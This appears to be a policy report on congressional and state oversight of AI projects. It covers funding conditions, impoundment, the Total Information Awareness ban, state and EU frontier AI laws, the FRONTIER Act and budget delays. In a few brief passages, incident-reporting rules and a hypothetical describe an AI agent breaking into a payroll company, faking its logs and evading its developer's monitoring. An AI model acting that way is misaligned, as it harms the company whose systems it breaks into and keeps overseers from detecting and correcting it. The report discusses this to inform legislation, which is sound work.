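A funding limitation is usually the strictest condition, because the agency has no lawful way to pay for the forbidden activity. Federal law also makes it an offense for officials to spend money Congress hasn't appropriated, and the Government Accountability Office treats spending on a forbidden purpose as a breach of that law. Officials who break it can lose their jobs, though they are almost never prosecuted.

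Expiry dates are another condition on the money. Unless Congress says otherwise, an agency can make new commitments with an appropriation for only one fiscal year, and then has five more years to pay the resulting bills. The agency must therefore return to Congress for new money each year, but the limit also makes it harder to sign a long testing contract or promise a researcher a three-year post.

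### Notice, permission and *Chadha*

Appropriators would like to approve agencies' changes of plan in advance, but the Constitution prevents them from requiring it. The leading case concerned Jagdish Rai Chadha, a student born in Kenya who had overstayed his visa. An immigration judge allowed him to remain in the United States, but in December 1975 the House voted to cancel that decision, using a power that immigration law then gave either chamber.

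In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held by 7 to 2 that the House could not veto an executive decision on its own. To change someone's legal rights, both chambers of Congress must pass a bill and send it to the president. A committee is only part of one chamber, so the same reasoning rules out a committee veto.

Under the spending law for Commerce and NIST, an agency must write to the appropriators at least 30 days before it moves more than $500,000 or 5% between programs, whichever is less, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025). For an office with $10 million, both limits are $500,000. Smaller changes also need a letter if they would create a new office or greatly expand an existing one, so NIST could not double CAISI's budget without notifying the appropriators.

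These rules need a baseline. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* treats any item with a dollar amount in a spending act or its committee reports as a separate program. Agencies covered by that bill then submit an operating plan, and the committee measures later changes against it. A named sum for CAISI is useful even when it is only a ceiling, because it gives appropriators something to compare with what NIST does.

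Agencies often wait for approval even when the law requires only notice. In 1984 President Reagan announced that he would ignore clauses in a spending law that required agencies to get committees' consent. House appropriators replied that they could remove both the consent requirement and NASA's freedom to exceed its spending caps. The scholar Louis Fisher recounts that NASA's administrator, James Beggs, then proposed an informal deal in which Congress would take the caps out of the law and NASA would promise not to exceed them without the committees' approval.

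NASA gave up little in practice, and the committees kept the control they wanted. But a deal like this works only while the agency fears losing money or flexibility, so it does much less to restrain an administration that wants the agency to shrink.

### When the president won't spend it

A minimum works only if the president releases the money. Richard Nixon refused to release billions of dollars, including grants to clean up water pollution, and Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. Under the act, the president can ask Congress to cancel funds and can hold them for 45 days of congressional session while it considers the request. If Congress does not agree, the president must release them. The president can also delay spending for a few practical reasons, but not because he dislikes the program.

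In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled in *Train v. City of New York* that Nixon's administration should have made the full pollution-control grants available. The Court based its ruling on the pollution-control law and did not decide whether a president has a constitutional power to withhold money.

President Trump and his budget director, Russell Vought, argue that the 1974 act is unconstitutional. In August 2025 the administration asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days were up. The Government Accountability Office considers this tactic illegal. In September the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion while a lawsuit continued. The order was provisional, but the justices thought the government would probably show that the act barred the kind of suit the aid groups had brought.

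If private groups can't sue, the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, may have to sue instead. He has rarely tried, and the funding could easily expire before a case ends.

Congress could protect AI funds from a late request to cancel them by making them available for two or more years, though the agency would then come before Congress less often. This would not protect CAISI if its funding were still set at "up to" a sum, because NIST could spend less on CAISI and use the money elsewhere without asking Congress to cancel anything.

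*Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, from the Stand Up for Science Foundation, which opposes cuts to research, describes growing concern in Congress about money that research agencies delayed, redirected or failed to spend. In its draft instructions, the Senate accuses the administration of ignoring earlier limits on cuts within the National Science Foundation. The Senate responds mainly by adding reporting and notification requirements, which seems a weak answer to an administration that has already ignored some requirements.

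### Total Information Awareness

In 2003 Congress went from fencing the money for a government data-analysis program to banning the program within eight months.

Total Information Awareness began in 2002 at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. It was meant to search large collections of records, possibly including travel, purchase and medical data, for patterns that might reveal a planned terrorist attack. John Poindexter, formerly Reagan's national security adviser, ran the office responsible. After newspapers described the program that November, members of Congress from both parties worried that it would let the government monitor ordinary Americans.

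Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon proposed a condition on funding for the Pentagon's Total Information Awareness program, and Congress included it in the spending law of February 20, 2003. After 90 days, no agency could spend money on research for the program unless the defense secretary, the attorney general and the director of central intelligence had sent Congress a report. The president could avoid the cutoff by certifying that the deadline was impractical and that stopping the research would endanger national security.

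The report had to cover how the department would spend the money, how well the system was likely to work, and how it would affect privacy and civil liberties. Another clause barred agencies from deploying the technology without a new law, except for military operations abroad and foreign intelligence aimed at non-Americans.

DARPA delivered the report on May 20, one day before the deadline. In it, the agency renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness, because the old name had given some people the impression that the government would build files on citizens. DARPA had met the condition, so its research could continue.

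Two months later, Wyden and Senator Byron Dorgan publicized another project in Poindexter's office, a market where traders could bet on political events in the Middle East, possibly including assassinations. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, and Poindexter resigned in August.

The defense spending law of September 30, 2003, then barred agencies from using any money for Terrorism Information Awareness. Congress closed Poindexter's office but let DARPA continue a few of its projects, including automatic translation and war games. The law also exempted certain "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence, described in a classified annex, but agencies could use them only abroad or against noncitizens.

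In February 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the program's most important parts had moved to a research office at the National Security Agency's headquarters. The core system was now called "Basketball", and a project to help analysts anticipate attacks was now called "Topsail". Harris later wrote that the new managers had not continued the research on protecting privacy.

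The required report gave members a fuller account of the work and kept the program on their agenda, but it is hard to say how much it contributed to the ban. The betting market embarrassed the Pentagon more, and without that scandal DARPA might have kept its money for at least another year.

The ban removed the program's leader, closed a large unclassified office and limited what the remaining tools could legally do. It did not stop the research, which became secret and harder for the public to follow. Defenders of the exception could reasonably say that Congress had objected to monitoring Americans, not to foreign intelligence. But Congress also lost the part of the program that dealt most directly with its objection.

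A ban on a named AI program would have the same weakness. Congress would do better to define the forbidden activity, such as deploying a model without an outside test, and apply the ban to every agency that might take over the work.

### Conditions on other public AI work

| Work | Sum | Condition and deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Department steering committee on advanced AI | No separate sum | Set up by April 1, 2026; report by January 31, 2027 | Report not yet due |
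| Government-owned AI infrastructure for defense | $46 billion requested | None yet settled | Congress has not approved the request |
| Energy Department work on AI models for science | $150 million | Commit the money by September 30, 2026 | Money has expired for new commitments |
| Genesis Mission | More than $320 million announced in December 2025 | Try to show a working platform by August 21, 2026 | Date has passed; no penalty attached |
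| National AI Research Resource | $30 million | Serve researchers and students; no completion date | Bill to make it permanent has cleared a House committee |

The defense act for fiscal 2026 required the Defense Department to form a steering committee on AI systems more advanced than today's, including artificial general intelligence. The committee must consider how the military should evaluate, adopt and govern such systems. A report is due four weeks after the new Congress begins, but the act is an authorization and doesn't withhold money if the report is late. It is unclear whether the department formed the committee by the April deadline. The report will be a better test of whether the department is doing the work, since a committee can exist only on paper.

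The fiscal 2027 defense authorization was still under negotiation on December 1. Lau and colleagues report that House leaders of both parties wanted it to include limits on AI chip exports. Those limits would apply to private sales, regardless of who funded the chips.

The largest sum is the $46 billion the administration requested for government-owned AI infrastructure in defense. It asked for the money through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass some budget measures by a simple majority. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding to Regular Appropriations*, the Pentagon prefers this route for large one-time investments because it is more flexible.

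House appropriators called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated". Reconciliation bypasses them, so they have their own power to protect, but their objection is sound because annual bills let Congress review a project each year and change the conditions. Providing a large sum at once gives Congress fewer chances to do so. Kristi Noem also used a reconciliation law to try to avoid the condition on detention visits.

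The $46 billion may not come through reconciliation. Chris Coons of Delaware, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations panel, said Congress was "out of time" for it, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. If the administration asks for the money again in 2027, a Democratic Congress could require outside safety testing before approving it.

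President Trump launched the Energy Department's Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The mission is meant to connect the national laboratories' computers and data so that researchers can use AI for scientific problems. The order directs the department to "seek to demonstrate" a working version for at least one problem within 270 days. Because this is a president's instruction to his own officials, Congress can enforce it only by making it a condition of future funding.

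Congress did attach conditions to some earlier money. The 2025 reconciliation law gave the department $150 million, available only until September 30, 2026, to organize the laboratories' scientific data and build AI models with it. The deadline encouraged officials to spend quickly but gave them no reason to check whether the models worked.

The National AI Research Resource gives researchers and students access to computing power, data and software. The National Science Foundation has run it as a pilot since 2024. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed $30 million in new money for it, apparently from the fiscal 2026 law. That would be three times the maximum for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it would buy little computing power by a leading developer's standards. The House science committee voted 29 to 0 in June to make the program permanent.

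Grants of this kind can carry conditions from the White House as well as from Congress. In May 2026 OMB proposed to give political appointees more control over grants and to restrict spending that conflicts with the administration's policies. Congress used the stopgap law to block the rule until December 11. If the block lapses, a university studying AI safety could face new conditions that Congress did not approve.

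Late in 2026 Trump told federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests about their government work and to coordinate their answers with it, according to Defense Daily. Several AI developers sell to the government, so a committee asking about those contracts may now receive answers that officials have helped prepare.

### Which conditions change what agencies do?

Agencies seem most likely to obey a condition when money stops automatically if they don't. The Pentagon delivered its 2003 report a day before the deadline because the research would otherwise have lost its funds. In 2025, a spending law required Commerce, NASA and the National Science Foundation to send spending plans by a deadline, but it did not withhold money from them. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, none of the three provided a substantive plan.

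The comparison is rough because the two cases involve different administrations and different kinds of report, but it suggests that putting a requirement into law is not enough. The Senate committee responded by proposing to limit the three agencies' freedom to transfer money between accounts. That is a real penalty, but it came after the agencies had gone much of the year without giving Congress a proper plan.

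A fence on funding gets Congress a report more reliably than it improves a program. Congress already receives quarterly reports on the costs and safety of the veterans' records project. The department still raised the limit on the project's main contract from about $10 billion to nearly $27 billion in August 2026. Oracle, the contractor, says the work grew to include three more years of services and more than three times as many veterans' records. Congress may have learned of the problems sooner from the reports, but it did not prevent the increase.

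Spending bans have a greater effect, but only if someone can enforce them. A court could block Noem's visitor rule because the judge could trace the restricted money. Nobody outside the government could trace the money for the classified successors to Total Information Awareness.

Congress should also consider who would suffer if it withheld money for AI. If it fenced a quarter of CAISI's $10 million until Commerce sent a report, and the report was late, CAISI would lose the use of $2.5 million and Commerce's leaders might hardly notice. Withholding money from a project those leaders want would work better. A 10% fence on the Pentagon's $46 billion would hold back $4.6 billion, enough to get the attention of officials and contractors.

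A funding condition should require evidence that the agency cannot produce on its own. An independent evaluator could test the system, send the results directly to the appropriators and report which requests for access the agency or its contractor refused. Congress would need to allow for delays the evaluator causes, or one outside group could hold up the whole project.

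## What can legislators require of AI projects they do not fund?

Legislators can require a privately funded developer to report incidents, accept outside audits or stop using a dangerous model. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each enacted some of these requirements. Congress was still considering its own bills in early December 2026. Most of the information goes to an agency, and legislators usually get a summary months later.

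| Route | Who receives the information first | What legislators see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to report | A named agency | Usually a yearly summary without company names |
| Mandatory audit | The auditor and the developer, and sometimes an agency | The public version, minus whatever the developer has blacked out |
| Power to stop work | The agency, then perhaps a court | Varies; one bill would send committees a copy of the order within three days |
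| Liability | The injured person's lawyers and the court | Whatever becomes public in the lawsuit |
| Contract terms | The agency that buys the product | What the agency hands over on request |

### State and European law

California acted first with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk roughly as the chance that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

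New York's RAISE Act, which amendments made similar to California's law, and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it goes further than the New York and California laws by requiring an independent audit. Large developers have until January 1, 2028, to meet its audit and framework duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

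| Law | In force | Normal deadline for reporting a serious incident | Who receives the report | Outside audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | Yearly from 2028 |
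| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office | Developers must test their models, but the act requires no yearly audit |

California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the attorney general's role in receiving the reports. The Illinois attorney general is elected but is not a legislator, so at least one elected official there should learn of an incident within days.

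The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behavior and keep track of serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

The maximum fines differ widely. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine a general-purpose model provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. A developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years spends $1 million about every two and a half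 hours. California's fine is unlikely to change such a company's plans, although a public finding that it broke the law might.

### What the auditor checks

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as part of a wider shift from self-reporting to independent verification. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out that Illinois requires a compliance audit. The auditor checks whether the developer met its obligations, so a developer that set itself low standards could probably still pass.

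The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most detailed bill before Congress, would require two kinds of review. Every large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own framework. The very largest would also need an evaluator, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough and to report at least every six months.

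Under the bill, a model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This test may be hard to apply. A company could argue that a model likely to speed up medical research justifies a higher chance of disaster, and the evaluator would have to weigh one guess against another.

Under the bill, evaluators would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and their reports would have to describe any important limit on that access. They would send each report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a redacted copy, which legislators would see. The bill would also bar a developer from hiring a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other.

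Congress would get one annual report on the system directly. In it, the Government Accountability Office would tell two committees whether there were enough licensed evaluators and whether they were independent of the industry.

California passed further AI laws in 2026, including legislation on auditors. Anthropic used some language from these laws in a draft federal bill that it shared with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

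### The bills in Congress

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, released June 4 | Incident reports within 15 days and audits twice a year, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 23, in committee | Incident reports within 72 hours, two kinds of audit and emergency orders |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Reported, not introduced | Wider incident reporting, and audits of AI systems that help build new ones |
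| SAFE AI Act | Outline, released November 19 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) | Introduced September 23 and 24, in committee | A pause on advanced AI, a new department and a permanent ban on superintelligence |

Neither chamber has passed any of these, and the introduced bills will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

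The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft from June, put CAISI in charge and recommended $100 million a year for it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July, gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and recommends no budget for that office. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote both, and three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act.

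The sponsors also changed what counts as an incident. The June draft included any failure of a model's safety measures, which might have produced a report every time a user tricked a chatbot. The FRONTIER Act drops that category and adds cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Commerce would get fewer trivial reports but would not learn about some near misses.

The FRONTIER Act would require a licensed evaluator only for "very large" developers, those with both more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. This would leave out a laboratory that spent $20 billion of its investors' money but earned only $4 billion. Anthropic's framework is more sensible because it would cover any developer of very large models that passed either a revenue test or a spending test. The Under Secretary could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds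 but not lower them, even if better methods let companies train dangerous models with less computing power.

It sets penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. OpenAI waited at least 29 days before telling Services Australia about the Medicare breach. A developer that took 29 days to report an incident to Commerce would be 26 days late and could owe up to $26 million.

The SAFE AI Act is less developed. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published an outline and are still asking experts for advice on the text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

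The House version of a bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban anyone from training or modifying an AI system above roughly 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could get up to 20 years in prison, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A president or Congress that opposed the department could prolong the pause by refusing to fill or fund its posts. The bill's supporters might welcome a longer pause, but the department would not have the staff to enforce it.

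### Who could stop a model?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could act on a preliminary finding, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. A preliminary order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

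The Secretary would have to send a copy of each of these orders to the commerce and judiciary committees of both chambers within three days.

The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to halt a model because of an imminent catastrophe. That would protect developers from improvised orders. But a Secretary who favored the industry could decline to act, and Congress would have no quick way to overrule that decision.

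Anthropic's draft is narrower. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and could do so only for a near-term risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Requiring a judge guards against political abuse, a fair concern when one official's order could cost a company billions. But going to court would take longer, and the judge would probably have to rely on experts from each side.

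Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further than that draft in a November 30 post. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he proposed letting the government block models it considered unsafe after independent tests. He also raised the possibility of a 60-to-90-day wait before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. A regulator could enforce a waiting period without agreeing with the company about how dangerous the model was, but it would need records of what the model did during that time.

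### Lawsuits and purchases

A lawsuit can reveal documents that a committee never sees, because a court can order a developer to produce relevant records. But judges often seal trade secrets, and many cases settle before trial, so legislators may learn little even if the risk of damages makes developers more careful.

The FRONTIER Act leaves state laws of general application alone, so injured people could probably still sue a developer for negligence. But it would protect licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the evaluator's willful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. This protection might persuade more firms to take on the work, but it would also remove one reason to do it carefully, which makes Commerce's power to revoke their licenses more important.

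States, like Congress, can use contract terms, but only with companies that want to sell to them. The FRONTIER Act would let states keep their own purchasing rules, so a state that lost its audit law might still ask its suppliers for audits.

### Promises or laws?

Elon Musk and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord in September 2026. The accord focuses on voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, and leaves open the possibility of later regulation, the Associated Press reports. A company that broke its promises would face no legal penalty, and the accord does not require companies to tell Congress anything.

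Supporters of flexible commitments have some good arguments. Companies can act on such commitments quickly. OpenAI named its first outside assessors about two months after promising them. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would give Commerce 180 days to write rules for licensing evaluators, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first license to hire a licensed evaluator. Detailed rules could also lock in tests that stop working, as METR's did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Critics of strict rules also fear they would slow American companies while foreign competitors carried on.

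Sara Jacobs, announcing the SAFE AI outline, replied that "no industry gets to police itself". Casar made a similar complaint about Amodei's proposals. "Blog posts are nice," he wrote. "Laws are better." A voluntary promise is least effective at restraining the companies that most need restraint, because a developer can interpret it narrowly, drop it when a competitor gets ahead or never sign it.

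The argument that AI changes too fast for legislation is convincing for detailed testing methods but weak for incident reporting. A legislature doesn't need to know the best safety technique to require a developer to report a break-in within three days, and that duty will not be out of date next year. It would make sense to put reporting, access and penalties into law and let an agency or licensed evaluators update the tests.

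President Trump has so far preferred voluntary measures. In the days before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, he signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). His administration's March 2026 plan for AI legislation also opposes a new federal body with broad power to write AI rules, according to Lennett's *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026). He might therefore object to the FRONTIER Act's new Under Secretary, although that official's power would cover only catastrophic risks.

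### Should federal law replace state law?

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws on a subject it regulates. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, has warned against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Opponents of preemption answer that states have acted while Congress has stalled. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that restricting states would be "a generational mistake". The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, also opposed the June draft. So did the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission, who said it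 "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

The patchwork of state laws is less of a problem for frontier developers than Houchin suggests. Only three states have passed comprehensive laws for them, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers those laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice. Because the laws are similar, a federal law could also copy most of their duties without making developers much less accountable. But states would lose the ability to respond if Congress's rules proved too weak.

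The proposals differ a good deal in how far they would limit state law. The June draft would have stopped states from regulating model development for three years. The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects (disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk) but has no end date. The SAFE AI Act would set a minimum that states could exceed. Trahan's reported revision would displace only weaker state laws, but Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to it.

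The FRONTIER Act's ban on state rules would apply as soon as it became law, but Commerce would have 180 days to set up incident reporting and developers would have a year to publish frameworks. In the meantime, a developer might have no enforceable duty to report an incident to the state or federal government. The bill bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations", and courts might have to decide whether that includes laws already passed. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties began.

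### One break-in under three laws

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a payroll company and copies its files, but nobody is hurt. The agent runs on a model that a large developer already sells in Europe, and the developer's staff discover the break-in at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 6, 2028. The table treats each law separately and assumes that Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced and Commerce has set up its reporting system.

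| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the developer have to report it? | Only if the agent also deceived the developer's monitoring in a dangerous way | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably, as a loss of control |
| Who must it tell? | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| By when? | Tuesday, March 21 | Saturday, March 11, under the EU's code of practice | Thursday, March 9, at 9 a.m. |
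| When would legislators learn of it? | By January 2029, in an anonymous summary | No fixed date | By January 1, 2029, in an anonymous summary |

Each law's definition of an incident matters more here than its deadline. California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the developer might not have to report this break-in. If the agent had faked its logs to hide from the developer's monitoring, and this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, the developer would have 15 days to report it. The FRONTIER Act does not require an injury.

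The five-day European deadline comes from a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they comply with the act. If the model had been unreleased, like some of those in the Hugging Face attack, it would be less clear whether the European duty applied.

California's emergency office may forward an incident report to the state legislature but doesn't have to. The European Parliament would have no automatic right to the report, though its members could question the Commission. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general, most of whom are elected, could sign up to receive incident reports. Congress would get only the yearly summary, which would arrive almost ten months after the break-in and would not name the developer.

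A congressional committee could ask Commerce for the full report, but first it would have to know that the report existed. It might hear about the break-in from the payroll company, but the company would have to have noticed it, since the FRONTIER Act doesn't require the developer to tell its victims.

Committees would hear much sooner if the Secretary decided that the agent posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary issued an emergency order on Friday, March 10, the four committees would have a copy by Monday. Congress could apply the same three-day rule to incident reports, with the developer named and the sensitive parts in a classified annex. A chair could then question the developer while its engineers still remembered the incident.

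## Does political scrutiny stop developers from acting on technical requests in time?

Political scrutiny rarely stops a private developer from doing anything urgent, because the company doesn't need a legislature's permission to halt a training run or buy security equipment. Staff on government projects can usually halt a run at once too, but they may wait months for money. Most of that wait comes from Congress passing its budgets late rather than from political scrutiny.

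### Hours, weeks, months and years

A technical request is a request from a project's engineers, researchers or security staff for something they need to proceed. The sooner they need an answer, the more a delay matters.

| Answer needed within | Typical request | Can a legislature delay it in a public project? | Can it in a private one? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours | Stop a run, or cut a model off from the internet | Only if a law makes staff ask first | No |
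| Weeks | Buy security equipment, or give an evaluator access | Yes, if money has to move between programs | Hardly ever |
| Months | Hire specialists, or add computing power | Yes, through late budgets and hiring caps | Rarely |
| Years | Build a data center | Yes, and Congress can cancel it | Sometimes, mostly through state and local permits |

Congress's control over spending slows a public project's expansion much more than it slows an emergency stop, because expanding work usually requires new money and stopping it usually doesn't. This pattern of delay is fairly safe.

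A government shutdown is a harder case because the staff who would notice a problem may be furloughed. Federal law lets employees keep working during a funding lapse to protect life or property. In October 2025, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, furloughed 1,400 employees and kept 400 at work without pay, according to Nuclear News' *NNSA furloughs 1,400 employees, pays contractors until end of month* (2025). A public AI laboratory could presumably keep a security team on duty in the same way, but it would need to choose the team's members beforehand.

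An inquiry into a private project could slow emergency work slightly by requiring the company to preserve its records. Engineers would then have to copy a compromised machine before wiping it, though careful investigators do this anyway to find out what happened.

New laws could deliberately add delays. Under the FRONTIER Act, a preliminary emergency order could keep a developer from restarting a model for up to 45 days. The Associated Press reports that some lawmakers also want certain companies to keep a "kill switch" to stop their systems after a breach. This should help companies stop their systems faster, provided the staff on duty are allowed to use it.

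### From April 2026 to September 2027

Suppose an agency asks Congress in April 2026 for money to test AI models in fiscal 2027. That fiscal year ends on September 30, 2027, about 18 months after the request.

Over eighteen months, the length of task AI can complete would grow about 23-fold if it doubled every four months and about sixfold if it doubled every seven.

| Date | Months after the request | Growth if doubling takes four months | Growth if doubling takes seven months |
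| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 1, 2026, when the fiscal year begins | 6 | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| March 31, 2027, a possible end date for the next stopgap | 12 | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| September 30, 2027, when the fiscal year ends | 18 | 23 times | 6 times |

These figures illustrate a mismatch between two timetables and are not a forecast of what AI will be able to do. Nobody knows whether either rate will hold for 18 months, and METR's measure of task length mainly covers software work.

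The March date is realistic. By November 30 the Senate had not passed any of the 12 annual spending bills (IBTimes UK, *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits Still*). Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate Appropriations Committee, expected another stopgap until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House said its list of requested exceptions could go into a stopgap running through March 31 (CBS News, *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*).

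A delay from October to the end of March would double the wait from six months to twelve. Passing budgets on time would solve only part of the problem, because agencies would still wait six months for their money.

Delay matters much more when Congress funds a particular test than when it funds researchers and computing time. The test may be too easy by the time a contractor runs it, as some of METR's tasks were for GPT-5.6 Sol, but researchers can write a harder one. Congress can reduce this problem by setting the amount and purpose of the funding and letting the agency choose the tests.

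### What late budgets do

The current stopgap holds most programs at last year's rate, bars new ones, and requires officials to take "only the most limited funding action" that will keep existing work going, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A—Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026). The Senate passed it 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

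The best recent evidence on delay comes from the Pentagon, which has operated under stopgap funding in all but four of the last 49 fiscal years. From 2011 to 2025, this funding lasted about 123 days a year on average. GAO's *Defense Budget* (2026) surveyed 74 programs that buy or develop equipment. Thirty-six reported schedule effects, such as late contracts or deliveries, but 33 reported little or no effect of any kind.

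GAO warns that its sample doesn't represent the whole department, so the results don't show that stopgap funding delays half of all defense programs. Many of its examples also rely on officials' accounts, and officials who want their money sooner have a reason to emphasize the harm.

Its spending figures are harder to dispute. In years when stopgaps lasted three months or less, the Pentagon had committed about 41% of its new research money by the end of March, compared with 31% in years when they lasted longer. By the end of September the figures were 84% and 81%, so most of the shortfall was a delay.

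Delays can still raise costs. A Texas military base estimated one maintenance contract at $579,000, but after delays under stopgap funding the quoted price was $1,445,000, about two and a half times as much. Inflation and a shorter work schedule can both raise the price when a contractor quotes again. An AI project that rushed to buy computing time in its last few months could also pay more.

Civilian agencies seem to have coped better. GAO's *Federal Budget*, a 2022 study of three of them, found that stopgap funding slowed hiring and added paperwork but caused no major disruption to services. In a 2013 GAO study of six agencies, officials at all six reported delaying hiring or contracts. An AI testing office might likewise keep its existing tests running but wait months to hire people for new ones.

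The effect of a stopgap depends on the funding Congress approves afterwards. CAISI's funding was $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, FedScoop reported, so keeping it at the old rate for part of 2026 did not delay an increase.

Fiscal 2027 could be different, since NIST has requested $28 million for CAISI. If CAISI spends at its old annual rate of $10 million until March 31 and Congress then grants the full request, it will have spent $5 million in the first half of the year and have $23 million left for the second. It would then have to spend more than four times as fast, and an office that already has trouble hiring specialists probably couldn't spend the money well at that rate.

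The White House could have asked Congress to make an exception for CAISI in the stopgap funding bill. *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes a 12-page list of requested exceptions, including ones for 22 Pentagon programs, the moon program, wildfires and disease surveillance. It mentions none for AI testing. Even an approved increase may not arrive at once, because the White House budget office still has to release the money, as Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026) points out.

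### The 2025 shutdown at NIST

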